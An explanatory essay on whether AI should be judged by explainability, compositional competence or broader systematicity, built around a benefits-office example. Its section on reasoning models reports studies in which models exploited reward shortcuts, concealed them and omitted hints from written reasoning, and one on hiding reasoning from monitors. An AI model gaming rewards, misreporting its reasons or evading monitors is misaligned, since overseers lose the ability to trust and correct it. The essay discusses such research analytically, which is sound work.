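# Explainability as One Part of Systematicity in AI, and What a Broader Standard Would Require

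## Three demands made of AI systems

An output of an AI system is explainable when someone can tell the people who rely on it how it came about, or why they should accept it. The research field of explainable AI works on this, and the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme on it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argued that the demand for explanations is one part of an older and wider ideal of systematicity, which requires a system's outputs to fit into a body of thought that is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and derived from few principles. Some other writers think explanation is the right thing to ask for. Others think that a different ability matters more, or that nobody should want full systematicity from a machine.

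Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to decide claims. Ana applies after being out of work for four months last year. The assistant refuses her claim, citing a rule that claimants must have worked without a break for the past twelve months. A week later Ben applies with the same four-month gap. The assistant grants his claim, citing a rule that anyone who has paid contributions for ten years qualifies. Ana has paid contributions for ten years too. Both explanations are true, in that each cites the rule that produced the decision. The assistant also doesn't confuse the facts. When a claim depends on who employed whom, it never mistakes "Ana employs Ben" for "Ben employs Ana", although the two sentences contain the same words.

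Something has gone wrong that neither letter shows. If ten years of contributions excuse a gap, Ana should receive her money. If they do not, Ben should not receive his. Another rule might distinguish the two claims, but the assistant cited none, and the files do not differ in any way relevant to either rule.

The assistant meets the demand for an explanation of each output in both cases. It also has compositional competence, the ability to understand and produce new combinations of known parts by the same rules as old ones, at least for employers and employees. But it fails the demand that its outputs fit together. Ana cannot discover this from her own letter, which is perfectly good, so someone has to compare the two files.

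Public bodies have long faced this last demand. Queloz points out that people expect judges, government commissions and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles and to apply those principles consistently, because otherwise the people affected can't check that similar cases are treated alike. An assistant that cites a new principle whenever it needs one makes this check impossible. Queloz names the problem after an old joke: "If you don't like my principles, I have others." Participants in this debate disagree, among other things, about whether a full explanation to Ana would have had to mention claims like Ben's.

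### Two kinds of opacity

People ask for explanations of AI outputs because of the way neural networks work. A network consists of simple units arranged in an input layer, "hidden" layers and an output layer. The units pass numbers to one another over connections whose strengths, called weights, are not set by hand. A large language model starts with random weights and predicts the next word of a text. A training algorithm then measures how far the prediction was from the actual word, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction likely to improve future predictions, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, puts it. The finished system contains no line that reads "refuse if the gap exceeds three months".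 If the network follows such a rule, the rule is spread across a great many weights. An engineer can look up every weight, but the function they jointly compute is too complex to understand. Research has made some progress, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities that most need explaining.

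This is mechanistic opacity, meaning that people cannot see how a network's internal computation produces its outputs. Queloz distinguishes it from rational opacity, where people cannot see what reasons support an output. Either can occur without the other. An engineer who traced Ana's refusal through every layer might still not know why a four-month gap should count against anybody. A clerk who checks the refusal against the rulebook has a reason for it without knowing anything about the computation. People accept human colleagues' arguments in roughly the same way, without inspecting their neurons.

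In *Deep opacity and AI*, Vincent Müller (2025) draws a similar distinction from data protection law. He argues that an applicant who asks why a system rejected her credit card application wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal story. Müller traces the worry about black boxes to the human practice of justifying decisions to one another, which he says has never required full transparency. The level of justification people ask for rises with the stakes. It is very high in courts and safety-critical work, and fairly low elsewhere.

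Müller also asks to whom a system is opaque. He calls it shallow opacity when a bank could find out its reasons but does not share them. In standard "black box" opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either, and in deep opacity they could not find them out even with their best efforts. If the office had refused Ana for a reason it had on file but did not give her, a letter would have solved the problem without any advance in the study of networks.

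*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects several other ways of dividing the subject. Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Anders Søgaard separates the question of why a network gives a certain output for a certain input from the question of why training produced the weights it did. These are mostly distinctions within mechanistic opacity. Jenna Burrell lists three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Her list cuts across the distinction between mechanisms and reasons, since an institution can keep either secret.

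Mechanistic opacity leads to demands on the model, from developers who want to see inside it to find out why it fails and build a better one. Rational opacity leads to demands on the outputs, mostly from users, who need to understand an answer, judge whether to believe it, criticise it or learn from it. Queloz's thesis concerns the demands on outputs, and he allows that developers may mainly need to understand the model. In an earlier draft, *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, he drew a sharper contrast, writing that explainability fails to capture what users want from AI. The published paper presents explainability as a facet of what they want. This is friendlier to people who work on explanations, and also more ambitious, because it includes their demand in his broader one.

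The two sets of demands are hard to separate entirely in practice. In this case, the assistant's letters are true by stipulation. An office that wanted to verify this, and to know that the rule in the letter produced the refusal, might have to study the model, even though it was interested in the output.

### Four senses of "the systematicity of thought"

"Systematicity" is a more ambiguous word than "explainability". "Thought" can mean the activity of thinking or the content that somebody thinks, and Queloz finds two senses in which people have called each of these systematic.

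In AI research, the most familiar sense of systematicity is a symmetry in what thinkers are able to think. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The symmetry holds for abilities, not beliefs. Hardly anyone who believes that humans walk dogs believes that dogs walk humans, but anyone who can think one can think the other. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who made this sense famous, took the symmetry to be an observed fact. He thought a mind capable of only one thought in such a pair was conceivable, but that no such minds exist. Other philosophers think the two abilities are more tightly connected. Queloz's draft adapts an example from Andy Clark in which somebody promises a robot that can think, but the robot can only say "The cat is on the mat" whenever a cat is on a mat in front of it. Unless it shows some sign of being able to think that the mat is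 on the cat, it is doubtful whether it is thinking about cats and mats at all.

A different sense, which Queloz calls microsystematicity, concerns the inner structure of a single thought. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, the thought that John is happy shares one part with the thought that Harry is happy and another with the thought that John is sad. Those who use the word in this sense generally treat the structure as all-or-nothing, so that a thought either has recombinable parts or has none. Queloz, following Evans, thinks the symmetry in people's abilities could just as well explain this structure as be explained by it. On this view, thoughts have parts because people acquire and exercise their concepts in connected bundles.

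Macrosystematicity is the degree to which many thoughts fit together into one ordered whole. Queloz measures it along five dimensions: consistency, coherence, comprehensiveness, principledness and parsimony. Unlike microsystematicity, it comes in degrees, and a set of thoughts can have very little of it even if each thought is well formed. For example, "Ana employs Ben" and "Ana employs nobody" are both well-formed thoughts with recombinable parts, but a record that contains both is inconsistent. The assistant's two decisions have the same type of defect, but the conflict is between the rules it applied rather than between two statements of fact.

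In the remaining sense, which returns to the activity of thinking, systematicity is what Kant called a regulative ideal, a goal that guides thinking but is never fully reached. Queloz compares it to the vanishing point of a perspective drawing, which governs how the lines run even though it is not an object in the scene. To apply the ideal to machines, he explains striving without appealing to desires or consciousness. A system strives for systematicity if it has a robust disposition to produce outputs that fit together, and to detect and correct those that do not, whether by itself or after outside feedback. He calls the task of building networks that do this the "hard systematicity challenge".

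The difference between order and striving for order is easy to miss, but it affects how an auditor tests a system. The auditor can measure the order in the assistant's decisions from a year of archived files. To learn whether the assistant strives for order, the auditor has to give it Ana's and Ben's files together and see whether it tries to resolve the conflict between them. The archive isn't enough, because it can be tidy only by luck, if no difficult pair of claims ever came in, and it can be untidy even in an office that corrects every conflict it discovers.

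### How the older sense lost its place

Order among many thoughts is by far the older concern. The Greeks used the word *systema* for flocks and military formations before the Stoics used it for the order of the world. In the sixteenth century, many Protestants were unsure what the new faith required them to believe, and their theologians began to publish surveys of doctrine called "systems". Philosophers copied them.

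Eighteenth-century philosophers developed the idea into a theory. Christian Wolff wrote an essay on the difference between a systematic and an unsystematic intellect, which a modern edition, Wolff (2019), *Über den Unterschied zwischen einem systematischen und einem nicht-systematischen Verstand*, prints in Latin and German. One section covers how to avoid contradictions in law. Writing in 1729, Wolff held that a body of knowledge is a system if its propositions are proved by other propositions already accepted as true, and he took Euclid's geometry as his model. Johann Heinrich Lambert described a system as a totality of ideas and propositions that can be regarded as a whole. Kant went further. In the translation by Guyer and Wood (1998), *The architectonic of pure reason*, he says that our cognitions must form a system and not "a rhapsody". By a system he meant the unity of many cognitions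 under one idea, which fixes the place of each part in advance, so that someone who knows the rest can notice when a part is missing.

Queloz treats Wolff, Lambert and Kant as sharing a sense of the phrase, but Blomme's (2015) *La notion de 'système' chez Wolff, Lambert et Kant* gives reason for caution. On Blomme's reading, Wolff bases the system on logical principles and Lambert on elementary concepts drawn from experience, while Kant breaks with both by putting the whole before its parts. Blomme also warns that Kant's notion of a system has very little in common with today's. Queloz's own notion seems to combine Lambert's and Kant's. His five dimensions start from a given set of propositions and grade how well they fit together, which is closer to Lambert, but he takes the guiding ideal from Kant. The argument about AI can survive this, since it depends on whether the ideal is worth having,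 not on where it came from. But calling it "the" traditional conception of systematicity understates how much these philosophers differed.

Then, in 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the phrase for the symmetry in thinkers' abilities, arguing that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain it. Their paper, *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, set the terms of discussion for decades. Researchers turned its notion of systematicity into benchmarks, and networks did badly on them. Queloz suggests that this probably left little reason to worry about more demanding kinds of order while the basic kind was still out of reach. That explanation is believable for cognitive science and AI, but the older sense stayed in use elsewhere. Nicholas Rescher was writing about the systematisation of knowledge in the 1970s, and in 2013 Paul Hoyningen-Huene published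 a book that makes systematicity the distinguishing mark of science. In machine learning the narrow sense is still the normal one. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systematicity as "a core aspect of compositionality", which does not cover whether Ana's refusal is consistent with Ben's award.

There are four positions on what to ask of the assistant. According to the first, explanation is the right demand, and what the office owes Ana is a true account of her refusal that she can understand and contest. Others put compositional competence at the centre, and Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that neural networks have yet to match the human form of it. Queloz holds that the office should want decisions that form an integrated body of thought, to the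 extent that the use requires it, and that good explanations are a part of this. Against any demand for full systematicity stand the value pluralists, who believe that there are many distinct values which can conflict and have no common measure, and whose case Queloz himself takes up in another paper of the same year, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*

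## The case for demanding explanations

Ana would have been much worse off without her letter, even though it did not show that the assistant had treated Ben differently. She learns from it that the gap in her work counted against her, so she can check whether the office got the months right, ask why a gap should matter at all, or apply again after a full year of work.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on uses like these, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People engage in it when they have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, or get mistakes corrected afterwards. They need it most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. Following T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a constraint on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty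 interest under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because evidence of wrongdoing can sometimes substitute for an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint, even though nobody had explained the rejections to Behm. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score still doesn't know what the employer took the score to show, so she can't tell whether she has grounds to object. She needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead,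 she also needs to know what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule.

This demand for reasons requires little information about the individual decision. An Australian welfare algorithm estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so it issued false debt notices to seasonal workers, who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct their own notices without knowing how the system had processed their file.

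An office can easily provide general rules, but they can be hard to use, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free help from experts, modeled on the caseworker. An expert who sees many files can also notice patterns that no single claimant could. A caseworker handling both Ana's and Ben's claims might well have spotted the conflict.

Vredenburgh thinks that when the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right to an explanation rules out procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. Welfare benefits are entitlements, so the office would face this stricter test. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues instead that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. It rejects, among other versions, a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. By Vredenburgh's own conditions,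 the right would lose its basis if audits and appeals protected Ana equally well without an explanation.

### Models that people can read directly

Vredenburgh allows an office to keep a complex algorithm and explain it through a simpler one whose outputs closely match. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that if the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler model must therefore be wrong about the original in some cases. If the two disagree in a tenth of cases, someone reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is for one of those cases.

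Even an explanation that closely agrees with a model's outputs may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what produced them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin worked with, both factors correlate with race. A second model could therefore use race to predict the first one's outputs fairly well, and an explanation based on it would falsely attribute a defendant's high-risk rating to his being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it used its own model to claim that COMPAS, a commercial risk score common in US courts, depended on race.

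Her alternative is to build models that are interpretable by design, which means restricting their form so that people can follow them directly. One method, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. At λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype one factor in a hundred, roughly 73 per cent of 130-factor forms will contain at least one error.

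Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey of the field, describes a stricter version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. According to the survey, this rule would probably keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions almost entirely.

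Her evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most one per cent, and the main gains came from understanding the results and repairing the data. This doesn't show that a short list of rules could read a claimant's letters and payslips, a task at which no interpretable model performs about as well as large networks. But the office could use a network to extract the dates and contributions from Ana's documents, and a published list of rules to decide her claim. Clerks would still have to check the extraction, but the decision letter would give Ana the actual reason for the decision, and the same rules would apply to Ben.

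### Why developers want the mechanism

A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often use explanations internally for troubleshooting and don't show them to users. In one case that Rudin describes, researchers found that their network was responding to the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network can do well at the hospital that supplied its training images and fail when the equipment changes.

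In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations of which features led to an output from explanations of how training made the model use those features. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the first kind shows operators what in the image misled it, and the second may show them where it will make the same mistake again. They also distinguish explanations that come from the decision process from rationalisations that another system constructs by observing from outside. A service robot can give its owner a plausible rationalisation for taking the long way round, but they think accident investigations and legal compliance require the true reason.

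A model may behave well in every test because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because it has learned what passes tests. The results would look the same in both cases, so safety researchers also want evidence from inside the model.

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers sets out a programme for this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states whose content can be put in a sentence, such as the belief that the office closes at five. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would use the algorithmic facts about an AI system, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, to list as many of its attitudes as possible over time. A log of the benefits assistant might include the belief that Ana was out of work for four months. If the log also included a goal of keeping spending down, the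 office would have reason to worry even if every letter cited a valid rule.

The proposal connects mechanistic and rational opacity, since it takes the computation as input and outputs something people can assess as reasons. Chalmers would also like the log to show, where possible, which mechanisms are responsible for each attitude, mainly to help scientists. He describes this as a highly nontrivial research programme. People can log even human thoughts only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour. A thought log would itself be an explanation, so researchers would need some way to establish that its entries were true.

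### What the law asks

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which in Ana's case is the office, not the company that built the model. The wording does not entitle her to learn how the office treated anyone else.

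It is unclear when people can first rely on this right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postpones the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged, and the Council of the European Union's amending text (2026) does not list it among the postponed provisions. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply, so a claim made under it today might fail.

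Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, so an office that already uses its assistant may have until then.

European data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every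 computational step would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Rudin complained in 2018 that European law left open whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court partly addressed this complaint by requiring that the principles be the ones actually applied. But its ruling concerns automated decisions. If a clerk genuinely weighs the assistant's recommendation before refusing Ana, Ana will probably need Article 86, which applies where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites an analysis that found the AI Act's provisions on explainability too abstract to yield specific metrics.

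### Four properties that cannot hold together

The Court wants explanations that are both true and short enough to understand. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and its explanation is completely faithful.

The proof depends on how they define each condition. They describe an AI's behaviour by the probability Q(y | x) that it gives output y for input x. They measure performance by −log Q(y | x), averaged over real inputs and their correct outputs. This number is small when the AI gives the correct outputs high probability. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from it, to any desired precision. They don't define interpretability, and assume only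 that an interpretable explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember a limited amount. They measure the environment's complexity by C(y | x), a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y when given x.

The central result, leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, is that on average

−log Q(y | x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y | x).

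The reason comes from data compression. A computer can reconstruct the AI's probabilities from a completely faithful explanation. If the AI gives the correct output a high probability, a few more bits can identify that output. The explanation and those extra bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. Suppose the correct answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI's average score is 2,000. The explanation then needs about 8,000 bits, or some 1,100 characters of plain English text.

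Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness, because they cannot simplify the world and will not accept a bad model or an unreadable explanation. Researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and those who govern AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. An exception is when people can accept a simpler, weaker model, which is close to Rudin's advice. A model's full set of weights counts as a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read it. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, reading a small model with seven billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, would take about seven years of reading day and night.

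The theorem is sound, but it restricts less than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a single output to be much longer than the output. In the example above, the 1,100 characters explain an answer of at least 1,400. If the output is "refuse" or "grant", the theorem sets no practical limit on explaining it.

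The bound may also be weak for long outputs. If many different replies would be equally good, even an excellent model gives each a low probability, and the first term can account for most of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang show that this does not always happen. But they admit that nobody can expect to calculate the complexity of a real environment, and that they are hypothesizing that it is high enough in practice.

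Ana also needs a slightly different kind of faithfulness from theirs. Theirs requires an explanation to reproduce the AI's behaviour, but Rudin's example of race shows that a model can do this while giving the wrong reason. Suzuki and Wang note that their argument extends to internal states if these count as part of the output. The output then becomes enormous, and so can the minimum length of its explanation. The result is therefore more discouraging for a researcher who wants a complete account of a network's internals than for a claimant who wants the reason for a refusal. Suzuki and Wang leave the question of how good an incomplete explanation can be for future work.

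### Whether reasoning models report their reasons

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If this text were faithful, it would be the easiest explanation to obtain. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested its faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular answer. The hint could be a professor's stated opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or a note that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it.

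Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so the models had not left the hint out to be brief. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a planted shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

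Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures show that written reasoning can omit the real cause of an answer, but they don't measure how often it does so today. The test is also biased toward finding omissions, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out and so has no need to write the hint down. But in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that when a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the model has to do part of the computation in the text. The models they tested could hide their reasoning from a monitor only with considerable help.

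This is not very reassuring for the benefits office. Comparing a four-month gap with a twelve-month rule is easy, and a capable model could do it, or react to something else in the file, without writing out any reasoning. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell a true account from a rationalisation. A better test than reading the text is for the office to resubmit Ana's file with the gap removed and everything else unchanged. If the assistant still refuses, the gap did not decide the case, or at least not on its own.

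### Whether explanation is the real aim

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that explanation is the right target. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a given technique achieves interpretability. Leue and colleagues have since compared four competing definitions of an explanation and stated that no universally applicable definition of an explainable system exists.

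Krishnan's other argument, which does not depend on definitions, is that people usually want an interpretable algorithm as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Treating interpretability as the goal itself draws attention away from other solutions. For example, an office that worries about discrimination can examine its training data and compare outcomes across groups. The case of Ana and Ben supports her, because two truthful letters did not reveal their unequal treatment. Queloz, who counts explainability as one part of systematicity, could agree with her that people want more than explanations.

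Defenders of explanation can accept that it is a means and still insist on it, because some of these aims are hard to reach in any other way. An auditor can test whether an X-ray model fails on images from new equipment, but only after somebody suspects that the equipment matters, and such suspicions often start when someone looks at what the network responds to. Vredenburgh already treats explanation as a means, since she works out what an explanation must contain by asking what people need it for. Outcome statistics can show that an office refuses too many claimants of a certain kind, but Ana cannot learn from them whether the office miscounted her months, or whether she should appeal, correct her file or wait until she has worked for a full year.

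## The case for demanding compositional competence

A truthful letter is of little use to Ana if the assistant has confused the firm she worked for with the people who worked for her. Compositional competence would prevent such confusions, but the demand for it comes from an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that the mind is not a neural network, and they did not ask what anyone should expect of a machine.

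Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" theory, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, against the connectionists, who hoped to explain thinking with neural networks. On the classical theory, someone who thinks that John loves Mary has inner symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged much as words are arranged in a sentence. The theory says that mental operations depend on this arrangement, so a mind can infer "P" from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are about, because the conclusion is literally a part of the premise.

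### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is too regular to be a coincidence.
2. A theory of the mind must therefore explain why the two abilities go together.
3. If people build thoughts out of symbols, the explanation is easy. Whoever can have one of these thoughts already has all the parts of the other, and the way of combining them.
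4. If the mind is a network in which a separate unit or pattern stands for each whole thought, nothing ties the two abilities together. Such a network could easily have one without the other.
5. Connectionists could wire a network so that it builds thoughts out of recombinable symbols. But then the symbols do the explaining, and the network is only the machinery that runs them.
6. So networks either fail as a theory of the mind or merely implement a symbol system.

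Fodor and Pylyshyn support the opening claim mostly by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn any page of a phrase book without learning the others, but nobody knows their native language this way. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, and can know the word for cats without knowing the word for conifers, so the symmetry belongs to grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected to find it in animals too. They were prepared to bet that any animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

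They made the same claim about reasoning. Nobody can infer that John went to the store from a premise that names him among two or four shoppers, but not from one that names him among three. The general theory of networks would allow a mind with this gap, or even one that could draw the inference only from premises it had learned on a particular day of the week.

An older argument for inner symbols started from the claim that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny this, because nobody produces more than a finite number, so Fodor and Pylyshyn made an argument that did not need that claim. In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2020) restates their argument using only four thoughts about who loves whom among John and Mary. He takes two abilities to be linked when a person would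 not have one without the other. Not every pair of abilities is linked this way, since someone who has never heard of Mary can think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary.

Language also has gaps. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anybody understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died, and Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that they did not know exactly how systematic language is. Critics have used such gaps against the argument. Aizawa answers that a theory still has to explain why thought is as systematic as it is, even if it is not perfectly systematic. That seems right, although the symbol theory must then explain the exceptions too.

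Fodor and Pylyshyn described four positions that connectionists could still take. They could insist that thoughts have no inner structure. They could accept the structure and try to explain thinking as association between structured thoughts, though nobody had such an account. They could present networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbol processing. Or they could limit their theory to mental processes that consist of statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted were very many. That doubt would have been a poor forecast of what statistical learning can achieve, but they were making a claim about people.

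### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the kind of explanation the argument requires with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. These could mean that Ana trusts herself, Ana trusts Ben, Ben trusts Ana, and Ben trusts himself.

The simplest way to build a mind that speaks this language is probably a lookup table that lists each of the four sentences next to its meaning. The mind would understand everything anyone could say to it in the language and pass every possible test. But suppose that every mind of this kind that anyone finds has all four sentences, and none has only three. The lookup table doesn't explain this, because a table with three entries would work just as well. A symbol system with two names and the rule "name, R, name" does explain it, since two choices for each of the two name positions make exactly four sentences.

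The difference also appears when something is deleted. Deleting aRb from the table leaves the other three entries intact, but deleting b from the symbol system leaves only aRa, because the other three sentences all contain b.

Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that these minds may contain a table, which may be the most efficient mechanism for such a small language. But they argue that a theory must also describe the minds at a level where the pattern is visible, and a list of four unanalysed items does not do this.

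A test score therefore cannot meet the challenge by itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Queloz notes that mathematicians have proved that networks with unlimited memory, precision and time can run any program that a symbol processor can. Connectionists could also decide never to build a network that can represent aRb but not bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this reply and said that it merely stipulates the result. They wanted to know how nature produces only minds that can represent bRa if they can represent aRb.

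Researchers who built benchmarks from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument turned a demand for an explanation of human minds into a standard of performance for machines. For example, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, apply this standard to a network trained by meta-learning for compositionality, a method meant to teach networks to recombine parts. They recognise that one successful network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but think that a learning method that reliably produced such networks would. Goodale and Mascarenhas are stricter, and complain that the inventors of the method never say how it guarantees or explains systematic behaviour. A reliable training method would at least be a mechanism of the sort Fodor and Pylyshyn said nobody had proposed, although someone would still have to find out why it worked.

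### How a network can store who loves whom

A network represents things as patterns of activity, which are lists of numbers, one for each unit. If John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), the obvious way to store both names at once is to add the patterns, which gives (4, 3). But this sum is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it doesn't record who loves whom.

A connectionist could avoid this by giving the network one feature for John as lover and another for John as beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the same John has to appear in both thoughts, whereas these two features would be no more related to each other than to any third feature, so a network could have one and lack the other.

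The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out a method for this, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each role in the sentence gets a pattern of its own. Let the lover be (1, 0) and the beloved (0, 1). To put a name into a role, the network multiplies every number in the name's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, and a separate unit holds each product. The result is a grid of numbers known as a tensor product. The network then adds the grids for the two roles. If a semicolon marks the start of a new row, the sentences come out as follows:

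John loves Mary: [1 0; 2 0] + [0 3; 0 1] = [1 3; 2 1]

Mary loves John: [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2] = [3 1; 1 2]

The grids differ, although they contain the same names and roles. To identify the lover, the network multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the lover's pattern and adds the products. For the first sentence, this gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, or (1, 2), which is John's pattern. Using the beloved's pattern instead gives (3, 1), which is Mary's. For the other sentence, the same steps give Mary as the lover and John as the beloved.

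With these simple role patterns, each name has its own column, as it would have its own location in an ordinary computer's memory. The method also works when the names are mixed together. If the lover is (1, 1) and the beloved is (1, 2), "John loves Mary" becomes [4 7; 3 4], and no single number in the grid belongs to John or to Mary alone. Multiplying the rows by (2, −1) still gives John's pattern, (1, 2), and multiplying them by (−1, 1) gives Mary's, (3, 1). Smolensky proved that exact recovery is always possible if each role has only one occupant and no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. To meet the second condition, a network needs at least as many units as it has independent patterns.

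The method can fail when a network adds several sentences together. The sum of the two sentences above is [4 4; 3 3], which is also the sum of "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A network that stored its facts as a sum could not distinguish John and Mary loving each other from each loving themselves. Smolensky describes the same problem for pairs of letters and shows that narrower roles can remove it. In this example, the roles "lover of Mary" and "lover of John" would separate the two cases.

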